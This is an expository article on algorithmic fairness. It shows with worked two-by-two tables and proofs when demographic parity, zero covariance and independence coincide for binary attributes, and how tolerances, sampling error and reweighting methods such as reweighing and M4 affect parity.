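# Demographic parity, covariance and independence for binary attributes: when decorrelation is enough and when it is not

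## Demographic parity, covariance and independence in a two-by-two table

Demographic parity holds when an outcome is equally common in every group of people. For example, it holds between women and men when a bank approves the same share of loan applications from each. Many researchers call it statistical parity. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi note in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) that it shaped the early literature on fairness in algorithms and has been used in practice, particularly in human resources.

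Statistics has two older concepts for describing whether group and outcome are related. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Independence means that knowing one does not change the distribution of the other. When both attributes are binary, demographic parity, zero covariance and independence are equivalent, so it doesn't matter which one is imposed. Otherwise the choice can matter a lot, because a method that removes correlation may leave considerable dependence.

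### One table, three measurements

For each of 100 job applicants, the sensitive attribute s records which of two groups the person belongs to, and the outcome y is 1 if the person gets an interview and 0 if not.

| | y = 1 | y = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| s = 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The interview rate is 30/50 = 0.6 in the group s = 1 and 10/50 = 0.2 in the group s = 0. The parity gap is the first rate minus the second, here 0.4, and demographic parity is the condition that this gap is zero. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses "demographic parity" for the gap itself, so a value of zero there means parity holds. Some auditors use the ratio of the rates instead, which for this table is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) lists both versions.

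The covariance is the mean of the product of the two variables minus the product of their means. The product s × y equals 1 only for the 30 people in group s = 1 who got an interview, so its mean is 0.3. The means of s and y are 0.5 and 0.4, so the covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

A covariance of 0.1 is hard to judge by itself, since its size depends on how much each variable varies. The correlation corrects for this by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations. A yes/no variable with mean p has a standard deviation of the square root of p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for s and about 0.49 for y, so the correlation is about 0.41. If both variables vary, the correlation is zero exactly when the covariance is, so "decorrelation" means making the covariance zero.

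Independence is a statement about all four cells. It requires that the share of people in each cell equal the share in its row times the share in its column:

- s = 1, y = 1: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, against an actual 0.3
- s = 1, y = 0: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, against an actual 0.2
- s = 0, y = 1: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, against an actual 0.1
- s = 0, y = 0: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, against an actual 0.4

In every cell, the joint probability differs from the product of the marginals by 0.1, which is also the covariance. A few lines of algebra generalize this match into a proof that demographic parity, zero covariance and independence are equivalent for two binary attributes. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021), call the step from zero covariance to independence "straightforward" without elaborating.

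An independent table with the same row and column totals would have 20 and 30 people in each row, so both groups would have an interview rate of 0.4.

### Which condition implies which

Suppose the outcome is a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Independence now requires the score to have the same distribution in every group. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) states this as a condition on cut-offs: for every value z, the same share of each group must score at least z. The paper also gives a weaker definition, "demographic parity in expectation", which requires only equal mean scores across groups.

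In general, independence implies equal group means, and equal group means imply zero covariance. The first implication holds because groups with the same distribution of scores have the same average. For the second, if the average of y is m in every group, then the mean of s × y is m times the mean of s, whatever numbers s takes. Since m is also the overall mean of y, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so the covariance is zero.

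Two groups can have the same average score but different distributions, as when one group's scores bunch around 0.5 and the other's split between very low and very high. If s has more than two values, covariance can also be zero even though the group means differ. With age bands, for example, the outcome may be most common in the middle band and rarer at both ends, in such a way that there is no overall linear trend. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) states as a proposition that equal average scores are necessary but not sufficient for independence. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) distinguishes between types of prediction. Equal means and independence are equivalent for a yes/no prediction, but for a continuous one, independence implies equal means and the converse can fail.

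### Labels and decisions

The outcome y may be a label in a dataset, such as whether a person repaid a loan, or the decision of a model trained on such labels. The arithmetic is the same for both, so the two are easy to confuse, but parity in the labels does not by itself guarantee parity in the decisions.

A model's decisions can have a different parity gap from the labels. Suppose that 20 of the 50 people in each group are qualified for the job, so the labels have a parity gap of zero. In the group s = 1, the model picks all 20 qualified people and 10 unqualified ones. In the group s = 0, it picks only 10 of the qualified people. The model is right about 80 of the 100 people. It picks 30 and rejects 20 in the first group, and picks 10 and rejects 40 in the second, which gives the table above with its gap of 0.4.

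A model can behave like this even if s is not among its inputs, because other inputs may be proxies that carry information about the group. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that deep learning systems can infer patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical scan with high accuracy, even after transformations that hide the obvious anatomical cues. The review concludes that fairness does not reduce to demographic balance in the development data. This matters for data balancing, which reweights or subsamples training examples until chosen attributes no longer correlate. Balancing changes the data, but only experiments can show whether the trained model's decisions change accordingly.

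### Why engineers reach for covariance

Although people usually want independence, many methods target covariance for computational reasons. Once the group memberships are known, the covariance is the average over individuals of each person's outcome multiplied by a fixed coefficient, s minus the mean of s. In the table, each interview in the group s = 1 counts +0.5 and each interview in the other group counts −0.5, so the covariance is (30 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5)/100 = 0.1. Changing one decision from no to yes moves the covariance by 0.005, whatever happens to the other 99 people. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) uses this decomposition to trace a covariance constraint's influence back to single training examples.

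The covariance is linear in the decisions. It is also linear in the weights on training examples, provided that each group's share of the total weight is fixed beforehand. The solutions that satisfy linear constraints form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and good algorithms exist for searching such sets. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022) gives this as the practical advantage of linear fairness constraints in general, but notes that they can miss a non-linear dependence on a continuous sensitive attribute. Full independence between a score and a group, by contrast, requires a separate condition to hold at every possible cut-off. A bank whose scores met all these conditions could later tighten its lending threshold and still approve equal shares of each group.

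Zafar and colleagues, in *Fairness Constraints* (2015), based an influential method on this property. A linear classifier separates yes from no with a boundary, and a person's signed distance from the boundary measures how far inside the yes or no region they fall. The method limits the covariance between the sensitive attribute and this distance. It uses the distance instead of the yes/no decision because the decision jumps as the boundary moves, which makes it awkward to optimise, whereas the covariance with the distance is a convex function of the classifier's parameters.

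But distance from the decision boundary is not binary, so the guarantee for two yes/no attributes no longer applies. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) collects several earlier counterexamples and attributes much of the problem to people far from the boundary. One person ten units inside the yes region can offset ten people who are each one unit inside the no region, so the covariance can be zero even when the groups receive yes decisions at different rates.

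### Whether parity is the right goal

Demographic parity is defined without reference to the true outcome, so an auditor can compute the gap for a model's decisions without knowing who was in fact qualified or ill. Most objections to parity as a standard of fairness also arise from this omission.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave examples in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) where statistical parity holds but individuals are treated plainly unfairly. In one, a company does business with the "wrong" members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro called parity "seriously flawed on two counts". First, a firm can satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and random people from another, as long as the percentages match. This may happen without any ill will if the firm has little data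 on the second group. Second, parity reduces accuracy when the true outcome is more common in one group, because even a perfect predictor then violates it.

The 100-person table illustrates the loss. Suppose y = 1 now means that a person has a disease, so 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second are ill. A test that satisfies parity must flag the same number in each group. If it flags 10 in each, it misses 20 ill people in the first group. If it flags 30 in each, it wrongly flags 20 healthy people in the second. Any number in between also produces at least 20 errors among the 100 people, whereas a perfect test would make none.

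Clinicians have good reason not to demand demographic parity from diagnostic models. *Towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) points out that they expect some diagnoses to be more likely in some groups, such as Alzheimer's disease in older people. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) reports large parity gaps between age groups for models that detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. It argues that equalizing prediction rates would add error instead of removing bias, because the condition is not equally common across age groups. Demirchyan (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness*, goes further and calls parity the wrong standard for diagnostic algorithms, since forcing it could endanger the more vulnerable group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, a guide for health professionals by Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues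 (2025), presents two families of fairness measures, error rates and calibration, both of which compare predictions with patients' actual outcomes.

Parity has a firmer, though limited, place in law. US employment law measures adverse impact by differences in selection rates, which Demirchyan identifies as an application of statistical parity. A difference does not settle the case, because an employer can defend the practice by showing that it is necessary for judging job-related qualifications and that no less harmful alternative exists. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar position in EU law, where statistical parity neither establishes discrimination nor rules it out.

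The best-known defence comes from the philosopher Tim Räz. In *Group Fairness* (2021), he reviewed the arguments of the 2011 and 2016 papers, found the case against parity "rather weak", and argued that parity has a distinctive role among fairness measures. Hertweck and Räz later restated part of the reasoning in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*. The main rivals to parity require equal error rates across groups, or require a given prediction to be equally reliable in each group. Räz calls both "conservative" because a perfect predictor satisfies them automatically. A model that reproduced the 100-person table exactly would therefore pass both tests, however the table's gap of 0.4 had arisen, but it would fail parity. Hertweck and Räz add that making an imperfect model more accurate does not necessarily bring it closer to satisfying the rival measures.

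Much depends on how far one trusts the recorded outcome. Hertweck and Räz mention predictions of reoffending, where the data record arrests, not crimes, so measured accuracy partly reflects how well the predictions match policing. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, use the example of credit ratings. If ratings reflect the real risk of default, adjusting them to achieve parity is a special intervention on behalf of one group. If the ratings are racially biased and the real risk is unrelated to race, a lender can achieve parity without losing accuracy. The objection from medicine is hard to answer where doctors can confirm a diagnosis, but much weaker where the label comes from a contestable decision.

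The mathematics applies whether or not parity is a good idea in a given case. Four kinds of evidence bear on when removing a correlation is enough to achieve parity. Proofs settle the question under exact conditions, and constructed counterexamples show where a guarantee stops, though not how often real data fall outside it. Finding that out requires benchmark experiments, which measure the dependence left in a classifier's output after a penalty is applied, and training experiments, which test whether models trained on balanced data make balanced decisions.

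## Algebraic proof that the three conditions coincide for two binary attributes

Write p for the share of people with s = 1, r for the overall share with y = 1, and c for the covariance of s and y. Let r₁ be the rate of y = 1 in the group s = 1 and r₀ the rate in the group s = 0, so that the parity gap is r₁ − r₀. The proof rests on one identity:

c = p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

The covariance is the parity gap multiplied by a number that depends only on the sizes of the two groups. If both groups have members, that number is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the gap is zero.

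### Deriving the identity

1. The product s × y equals y for people in the group s = 1 and 0 for everyone else, so its mean is p × r₁.
2. The covariance subtracts the product of the two means, which is p × r. This gives c = p × r₁ − p × r = p(r₁ − r).
3. The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by group size: r = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀.
4. Substituting this for r gives r₁ − r = (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), and therefore c = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

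In the table of 100 job applicants, half have s = 1, so p(1 − p) = 0.25. Dividing the covariance of 0.1 by 0.25 gives the parity gap of 0.4.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of s, so the gap equals the covariance divided by the variance of s. This ratio is the slope of the least-squares line for predicting y from s. Because s takes only two values, one unit apart, the line passes through the two group averages and its slope is the difference between them.

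Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this identity as Theorem 5.2 of *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They define the gap as an absolute value, so their version is gap = |covariance| / variance of s. Their method turns raw data into representations on which other people can build models, and they want to bound the parity gap of any such model. To search for the worst case, they train an adversary, a model that tries to guess each person's group from the representation. The data fix p, and therefore the variance of s, so the adversary whose guesses have the largest absolute covariance with the group also has the largest parity gap.

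Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, who made their remark on binary variables in 2021, also had a practical use for the equivalence. Their main algorithm requires the engineer to tune a target rate that every group should match. The covariance version needs no target, but it handles only binary sensitive attributes.

None of the four steps requires y to be binary. If y is a score, r₁ and r₀ become average scores, and the identity links the covariance to the difference between them. Step 2 also works for any number of groups, and *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way. The covariance between an output and membership of a group is then the group's share times the difference between the group's mean and the overall mean. Only the step from parity to independence requires a binary outcome.

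### From one number to four cells

Independence is a condition on all four cells of the table, while the covariance is a single number. One number is enough because the row and column totals leave the table very little freedom. The mean of s × y is the share of people in the cell s = 1, y = 1, so that share must be pr + c. The cell beside it must bring the row total to p, the cell below it must bring the column total to r, and the last cell must bring the whole table to 1:

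| | y = 1 | y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | pr + c | p(1 − r) − c |
| s = 0 | (1 − p)r − c | (1 − p)(1 − r) + c |

If c = 0, every cell is the product of its row share and its column share, so s and y are independent. Otherwise, all four cells differ from their products by the same amount, which is why the deviation in the applicants' table was 0.1 in every cell.

The result predates its use in fairness research. Scutari (2010) proves it in two lines in *Measures of Variability for Bayesian Network Graphical Structures*, which studies how stable the links in Bayesian networks are. The proof only needs to cover the cell where both variables equal 1, because that cell and the row and column totals determine the other three.

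The covariance also equals P(1,1) × P(0,0) − P(1,0) × P(0,1), where the first number in each bracket is s and the second is y. For the applicants this is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1. Dai, Ding and Wahba (2012), in *Multivariate Bernoulli distribution*, connect this form to the odds ratio, which divides the two products instead of subtracting them. The odds of an interview are 30 to 20 in one group and 10 to 40 in the other, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.25 = 6. The paper shows that two binary variables are independent exactly when the logarithm of this ratio is zero, meaning that the odds are the same in both groups. The logarithm is undefined if a cell is empty, for instance if nobody in one group gets an interview, but the covariance can still be computed.

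Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved, in *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, that a covariance of at most ρ limits the parity gap to at most ρ/(p(1 − p)). They assumed "quadrant dependence", which roughly means that the two variables depart from independence in the same direction at every pair of cut-offs, and gave experimental evidence that this usually holds. The four-cell table shows that it always holds for a yes/no decision and two groups, because there is only one pair of cut-offs to check, and the departure there is c. In this case, their upper bound becomes the exact identity.

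### Why no nonlinear relation can remain

Covariance detects only linear relations, but any dependence between two binary variables is linear, so zero covariance implies that they are independent. The usual warning that dependence can remain when covariance is zero, which *Dr. FERMI* (2023) repeats in a discussion of fairness penalties, therefore does not apply to them.

Any function f of s can be written as f(s) = a + bs, with a = f(0) and b = f(1) − f(0), because s is either 0 or 1 and a straight line can pass through any two points. For example, s² = s, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The same is not true of a variable with the values −1, 0 and 1, because its squares are 1, 0 and 1, and no straight line fits all three points.

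Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded function of one has zero covariance with every bounded function of the other. For binary s and y, every function of s has the form a + bs and every function of y has the form a′ + b′y. The covariance of two such functions is b × b′ × c, where c is the covariance of s and y. If c is zero, all these covariances are zero, so s and y are independent.

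Statisticians measure dependence of any shape with the maximal correlation, the highest correlation obtainable by applying one function to each variable. *Node-private community estimation in stochastic block models* (2026) uses the fact that for binary variables it equals the ordinary correlation, "since all functions of Bernoulli variables are linear". A Bernoulli variable takes the values 0 and 1. Replacing the two values of each variable with any two different numbers can change the sign of the correlation but not its size. If the ordinary correlation is negative, the maximal correlation equals its absolute value. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024) gives an explicit formula from the four cells.

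More elaborate dependence measures therefore add no further constraint when the covariance is zero. *Dr. FERMI* lists mutual information, which compares each cell with the product of its row and column totals on a logarithmic scale. For one binary pair, it is zero for exactly the same tables as the covariance, so requiring independence adds nothing to requiring decorrelation. Away from zero, mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of a small gap, so halving the gap cuts it to about a quarter, and a penalty based on it may act differently during training from one based on covariance.

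### Empty groups

The proof requires both groups to have members, that is, 0 < p < 1. If nobody has s = 1, then s is constant, so it has zero covariance with any variable and is independent of it. But the parity gap is undefined, because the rate in the empty group is 0/0.

This can happen even if the full dataset contains both groups, because neural networks usually train on small random batches. If 1% of people belong to the group s = 1, about 53% of batches of 64 contain none of them. A covariance penalty computed within each batch is zero for those batches, however differently the model treats the two groups.

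The three conditions still agree when the outcome is constant. If a bank rejects everyone, both groups have an approval rate of zero, so the covariance and the gap are both zero and independence holds. Only the correlation is undefined, since it requires dividing by the standard deviation of y, which is zero.

### Small groups and tolerances

Engineers rarely get a covariance of exactly zero. They set a tolerance and accept anything below it. Here the equivalence gives way, because the same covariance can mean very different parity gaps. Dividing the identity by p(1 − p) gives

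parity gap = c / (p(1 − p))

With groups of equal size, a covariance of 0.001 means a gap of 0.4 percentage points. If one group makes up 1% of the population, the same covariance means a gap of about 10 percentage points. The bank could approve 50% of the majority and only 40% of the minority and still report a covariance of about 0.001 in absolute value.

When one group is very small, a tolerance on the covariance may exclude nothing. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the covariance cannot exceed p(1 − p). If one person in a thousand belongs to the minority, p(1 − p) is 0.000999. A tolerance of 0.001 then permits every possible set of decisions, including approving the whole majority and rejecting the whole minority.

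Correlation is less sensitive to group size, but not immune. Written with the correlation instead of the covariance, the identity becomes

parity gap = correlation × √( r(1 − r) / (p(1 − p)) )

The group sizes now appear under a square root. The table below compares the two kinds of tolerance when half of all outcomes are positive.

| Share of the smaller group | Largest gap if covariance is at most 0.001 | Largest gap if correlation is at most 0.01 |
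|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.101 | 0.050 |
| 0.1% | no limit | 0.158 |

A correlation tolerance also has a weakness when the outcome is rare, because it can allow a large ratio between the groups' rates. Suppose the groups are equal in size and only 1% of people receive a benefit. A correlation of 0.05 then corresponds to rates of about 1.5% and 0.5%. The gap is only one percentage point, but the lower rate is 1/3 of the higher one, the same ratio as for the job applicants, whose correlation was 0.41.

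The strictness of a covariance tolerance also depends on how the programmer codes the variables. Some programs use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Recoding both variables this way quadruples the covariance without changing the decisions, so two teams with a tolerance of 0.001 may be enforcing different standards.

How much group size matters depends on the dataset. In the Adult census data, a common benchmark for fairness methods, Shkabrii and colleagues count 32.5% women, so a covariance of 0.001 means a gap of 0.0046, only slightly more than with equal groups. But when they divide the defendants in the COMPAS data on reoffending by gender and age, young women make up only 5%, and a covariance of 0.001 means a gap of 0.021 between them and everyone else. Their bound for several groups also grows as the smallest groups shrink, because it multiplies the combined size of the covariances by a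 constant of up to √2 divided by the smallest group's share.

Hu and colleagues noticed the same effect in their two-group bound, which is tightest when the groups are equal in size. They added that nature typically determines the group sizes, which are hard to change. That is true of a population, but reweighting can change the proportions in training data.

A covariance tolerance of ε × p(1 − p) keeps the parity gap to at most ε. For a gap of 0.05 and a minority of 1%, the tolerance is about 0.0005. Measuring and reporting the gap directly is easier.

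### Sampling error

The identity holds exactly in any sample, because a sample has its own two-by-two table. A sample covariance of zero therefore means a sample gap of zero, though the gap in the population may not be zero.

The standard test for a two-by-two table uses the chi-square statistic, which equals the number of people times the squared correlation. For the 100 applicants, the squared correlation is 1/6, so the statistic is about 16.7. If group and outcome were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups.

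The same formula shows how large a gap a test can fail to detect. With 100 people, any correlation below about 0.196 passes. If the groups are equal in size and half of the outcomes are positive, that is a gap of almost 20 percentage points. A larger sample helps less if the minority is small. With 10,000 people of whom 100 belong to the minority, a gap of nearly 10 points can still pass.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain the measured gap is. Suppose 20 of 50 people in each group get an interview, so the measured gap is exactly zero. The usual approximate 95% interval for the population's gap runs from −0.19 to 0.19. If the groups instead have 10 and 90 members, and 40% of each get an interview, the interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.32. Narrowing it to ±0.01 would require about 37,000 people, even with equal groups.

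Luo and colleagues account for this uncertainty in their method. They compute a confidence interval for the adversary's gap on held-out data and take the end farther from zero. The method releases a representation only if that value is within the user's limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. They compute the intervals with Student's t-test, which relies on the sample being reasonably large. They also tried Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size, but found it too conservative for their data. For the measured zero with 50 people in each group, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of about ±0.38, twice as wide.

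Separate data matter because an algorithm that forces the covariance to zero on its training sample will show zero there whatever the covariance is in the population. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove a bound for algorithms that fit their decision rule to the same sample on which they enforce parity. The bound adds terms for sampling error to the gap allowed in the sample. These terms shrink slowly as the sample grows, and with two groups, 100,000 people and 95% confidence, they still come to about 0.14. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual gap may be far smaller.

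### The reach of the proof

The proof holds whenever the probabilities are exact and both groups are non-empty, regardless of how any dependence arose. But it covers only one pair of variables. With several attributes, every pair of variables can be uncorrelated while three variables are still jointly dependent.

Zero covariance also describes only the population over which the averages are taken. A company's overall interview rates could match even though one office interviews the first group at a higher rate and another office does the same for the second. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic show that no deterministic yes/no classifier can avoid such differences under every possible way of dividing the population, unless it gives almost everyone the same answer or its inputs carry no information about the sensitive attribute. An engineer who wants zero covariance within subgroups therefore has to specify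 those subgroups in advance.

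## The same proof for weighted data, and how the weights are found

Survey statisticians give more weight to people whom their sampling method tends to miss, and engineers weight training data to remove a correlation. Demographic parity, zero covariance and independence are also equivalent for weighted data, by the same proof. Finding the weights is harder. The constraint that makes the search easy implies parity only if the weighted group sizes also match their targets.

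### The weighted distribution

Each example has a weight q that is zero or positive, and E[·] is the plain average over all examples. The weighted mean of a variable z is E[qz]/E[q]. An example with weight 2 counts as much as two examples with weight 1, and an example with weight 0 has no effect.

Let p′ be the weighted share of examples with s = 1 and r′ the weighted mean of y. The weighted covariance is

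c′ = E[qsy]/E[q] − p′ × r′

The weighted shares of the four cells are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution and the earlier proof still applies. The weighted covariance therefore equals p′(1 − p′) times the weighted parity gap. If both groups have nonzero weight, a weighted covariance of zero means parity and independence under the weighted distribution.

### A constraint that is linear in the weights

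Searching for such weights directly is awkward because p′ and r′ both depend on the weights, so the covariance contains a product of two unknowns. As a result, the average of two solutions may not be a solution. Suppose one set of weights gives an independent table in which 90% of examples have s = 1 and 90% have y = 1, and another gives an independent table in which both shares are 10%. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a table with a covariance of 0.16 and a parity gap of 0.64.

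Fixing the group share in advance removes the difficulty. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, take this route to balance the data for models that learn to match images with their captions. They define two quantities:

- Representation bias is the largest distance between any sensitive attribute's share in the data and its target prevalence π. If the target is 50% women and the data contain 20%, the bias is 0.3.
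- Association bias is the largest absolute parity gap between any sensitive attribute and any outcome, for example between perceived gender and the label "pilot".

They leave π open, because the right target depends on the context. For one attribute and one outcome, their condition for zero association bias is

E[q(s − π)y] = 0

Each example contributes its weight times a fixed number, (s − π)y, so the condition is linear in the weights. The derivation takes three steps:

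1. Multiplying out gives E[q(s − π)y] = E[qsy] − π × E[qy].
2. Dividing by E[q] turns the right-hand side into the weighted mean of s × y minus π × r′.
3. If π equals p′, this is the weighted covariance c′.

The third step is where the group sizes matter. In their appendix, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replace π with E[qs]/E[q], the actual weighted share, and only afterwards bring in the constraint that makes the two equal. Without that constraint, the same algebra gives

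E[q(s − π)y]/E[q] = c′ + (p′ − π) × r′

The extra term can cancel a real covariance. Suppose the target is π = 0.5, but the weighted share of s = 1 is 0.6 and the weighted mean of y is 0.4. The condition then holds when c′ = −0.04, as in this table:

| | y = 1 | y = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| s = 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The rates are 1/3 and 1/2, a parity gap of −0.167. The condition requires the group s = 1 to make up a share π of the examples with y = 1. Here it makes up half of them, as required, but 60% of everyone. A table can also fail the condition when parity holds. If 24 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 had y = 1, this would happen even though both groups would have a rate of 0.4.

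A second linear condition closes the loophole:

E[q(s − π)] = 0

It holds exactly when p′ = π. Together, the two conditions require the group's share among the positive examples to equal its share among all examples, which is independence.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* uses the same kind of constraint but does not have this problem. Its algorithm changes only a model's decisions, so the actual group share is known and fixed. The paper's impossibility proof also contains a more general form of the identity, which subtracts a constant β from y and turns the extra term into (p′ − π)(r′ − β). An engineer could therefore make the term vanish, whatever the group sizes, by fixing the weighted outcome rate at β instead of fixing the group share.

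### What the tolerances allow

In practice both conditions have tolerances, ε_D for association and ε_R for representation. With weights scaled to average 1, the conditions become |E[q(s − π)y]| ≤ ε_D and |E[q(s − π)]| ≤ ε_R. The second keeps p′ within ε_R of π. By the identity above, the covariance can then be at most ε_D + r′ × ε_R in absolute value, so

|parity gap| ≤ (ε_D + r′ × ε_R) / (p′(1 − p′))

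Suppose both tolerances are 0.001 and 40% of the weighted examples have y = 1. If the group's target share is 50%, the largest possible gap between the two groups' rates of y = 1 is about 0.006. If the target is 1%, it is about 0.16. For example, among 1,000 equally weighted people, 5 of the 9 in the small group and 395 of the other 991 could have y = 1. Both conditions would hold, but the rates would be 56% and 40%. If ε_R is as large as π, every member of the group may get zero weight.

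A target of 1% is realistic. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their algorithm, they set targets of 1% for every age group and 12% for each perceived gender.

If the weights average η instead of 1, the paper's stated conditions are looser by a factor of roughly 1/η. The published pseudocode avoids this by subtracting the tolerance before multiplying by the weight.

### Reweighing: weights from a formula

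For one pair of binary attributes, no search is necessary. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each example the weight

P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is the share that the example's cell would have under independence, and the denominator is its actual share. They call the method "reweighing". For the 100 job applicants it gives:

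| Cell | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, y = 1 | 30 | 0.2/0.3 = 0.667 | 20 |
| s = 1, y = 0 | 20 | 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| s = 0, y = 1 | 10 | 0.2/0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| s = 0, y = 0 | 40 | 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted interview rate of 0.4. Kamiran and Calders's example has ten applicants, with four of five men and two of five women accepted. It produces the same four weights because its proportions match those of the 100-person table with acceptance and rejection swapped.

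Reweighing leaves every label unchanged, whereas "massaging" changes labels until the gap disappears. The number of labels to change in each group is the total number of people times the covariance. For the 100 applicants that is 10, so massaging would change ten labels in the group s = 1 from interview to no interview, and ten in the other group from no interview to interview.

Reweighing is one of many solutions. The odds ratio in the original table is 6, and weights that are constant within each cell produce independence exactly when they cancel it:

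(weight of cell 1,1 × weight of cell 0,0) / (weight of cell 1,0 × weight of cell 0,1) = 1/6

If the weights average 1, reweighing is the only solution that also preserves the original group sizes and the overall rate of y.

Weights that depend on s alone cannot remove the parity gap. They multiply both cells in a row by the same number, so the rate within each group stays the same. Tripling the weight of everyone in the group s = 1 gives 90 weighted interviews and 60 rejections, so that group's rate is still 0.6, against 0.2 for the other group. Equalizing only the numbers of women and men in a dataset therefore leaves the parity gap unchanged.

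The covariance does change in this example, from 0.1 to 0.075, because the groups are now unequal in size. An optimiser that minimised only the covariance could therefore reduce it by giving one group almost no weight, while leaving the gap unchanged. This is another reason to constrain representation as well as association.

### Empty and nearly empty cells

If a combination of two attributes never occurs in the data, weights can make the attributes independent only by making one of them constant. For example, if a photo collection contains no women labelled as pilots, the weighted share of female pilots is zero whatever the weights. Independence requires this share to equal the weighted share of women times the weighted share of pilots, so the weights would have to remove every woman or every pilot. The reweighing formula fails visibly because it divides by zero for the missing combination.

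Weights can still be found when a cell is nearly empty, but they are very uneven, which makes estimates less precise. If only 1 person in the group s = 0 had an interview instead of 10, and 49 had none, that person's weight would be 15.5. Statisticians often measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is about 83 for the original table and about 30 for this one. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) bounds a closely related ratio, and the upper bound also grows without limit as the smallest cell empties.

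*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) assumes that no cell is empty. In one of the abusive-comment datasets it studies, 57.4% of the comments containing the word "gay" were toxic, against 9.6% of all comments. The paper weights each comment by Q(y)/P(y | s), where Q(y) is the engineer's desired rate for label y and s records the identity terms in the comment. If Q(y) is the rate in the data, this is the reweighing formula. A toxic comment containing "gay" would then have a weight of about 0.17, and a non-toxic one about 2.1.

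Zhang and colleagues justify the weights by supposing that the data came from an ideal world in which identity and toxicity are independent, and that prejudice determined which comments reached the dataset. They assume that selection depends only on identity and label, that every combination has some chance of selection, and that each identity is as common in the dataset as in the ideal world. Under these assumptions, the average weighted loss on the biased data equals the average unweighted loss in the ideal world, for any classifier and any loss function.

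### M4: weights for many attributes at once

The formula becomes impractical when there are many attributes. Ten sensitive attributes and thirty occupations, all yes/no, define 2⁴⁰ cells, or about a trillion, and most would be empty. The linear conditions are far fewer: 300 for association and 10 for representation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues solve them with an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4, which chooses the weights that minimise

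½ E[u(q − η)²] + V × (total violation of the conditions)

subject to an average weight of η and a cap Q on every weight. The first term keeps weights close to their average. The number u is an example's utility, such as its image quality, and a high value makes it costlier to move that example's weight away from η in either direction. The violation of a condition is the amount by which it exceeds its tolerance.

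The conditions enter as a soft penalty because they may conflict, and then no weights satisfy them all. V sets the price of a violation. The 100-person table shows the effect, with equal utilities, an average weight of 1, a target of 50%, no tolerances and a cap too high to matter:

| Cell | Reweighing | M4 with V = 2 or more | M4 with V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, y = 1 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
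| s = 1, y = 0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| s = 0, y = 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| s = 0, y = 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weighted rate, s = 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Weighted rate, s = 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

With a high enough V, M4 reaches parity exactly. Its weights stay slightly closer to 1 than those from reweighing, but the overall interview rate drops from 40% to 36% because none of its conditions keeps that rate fixed. With V = 1, the penalty is too small and half of the original gap remains, even though some weights would give exact parity. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* measures closeness to equal weights by entropy instead of squared distance. Using entropy under the same conditions would give an interview rate of 38%.

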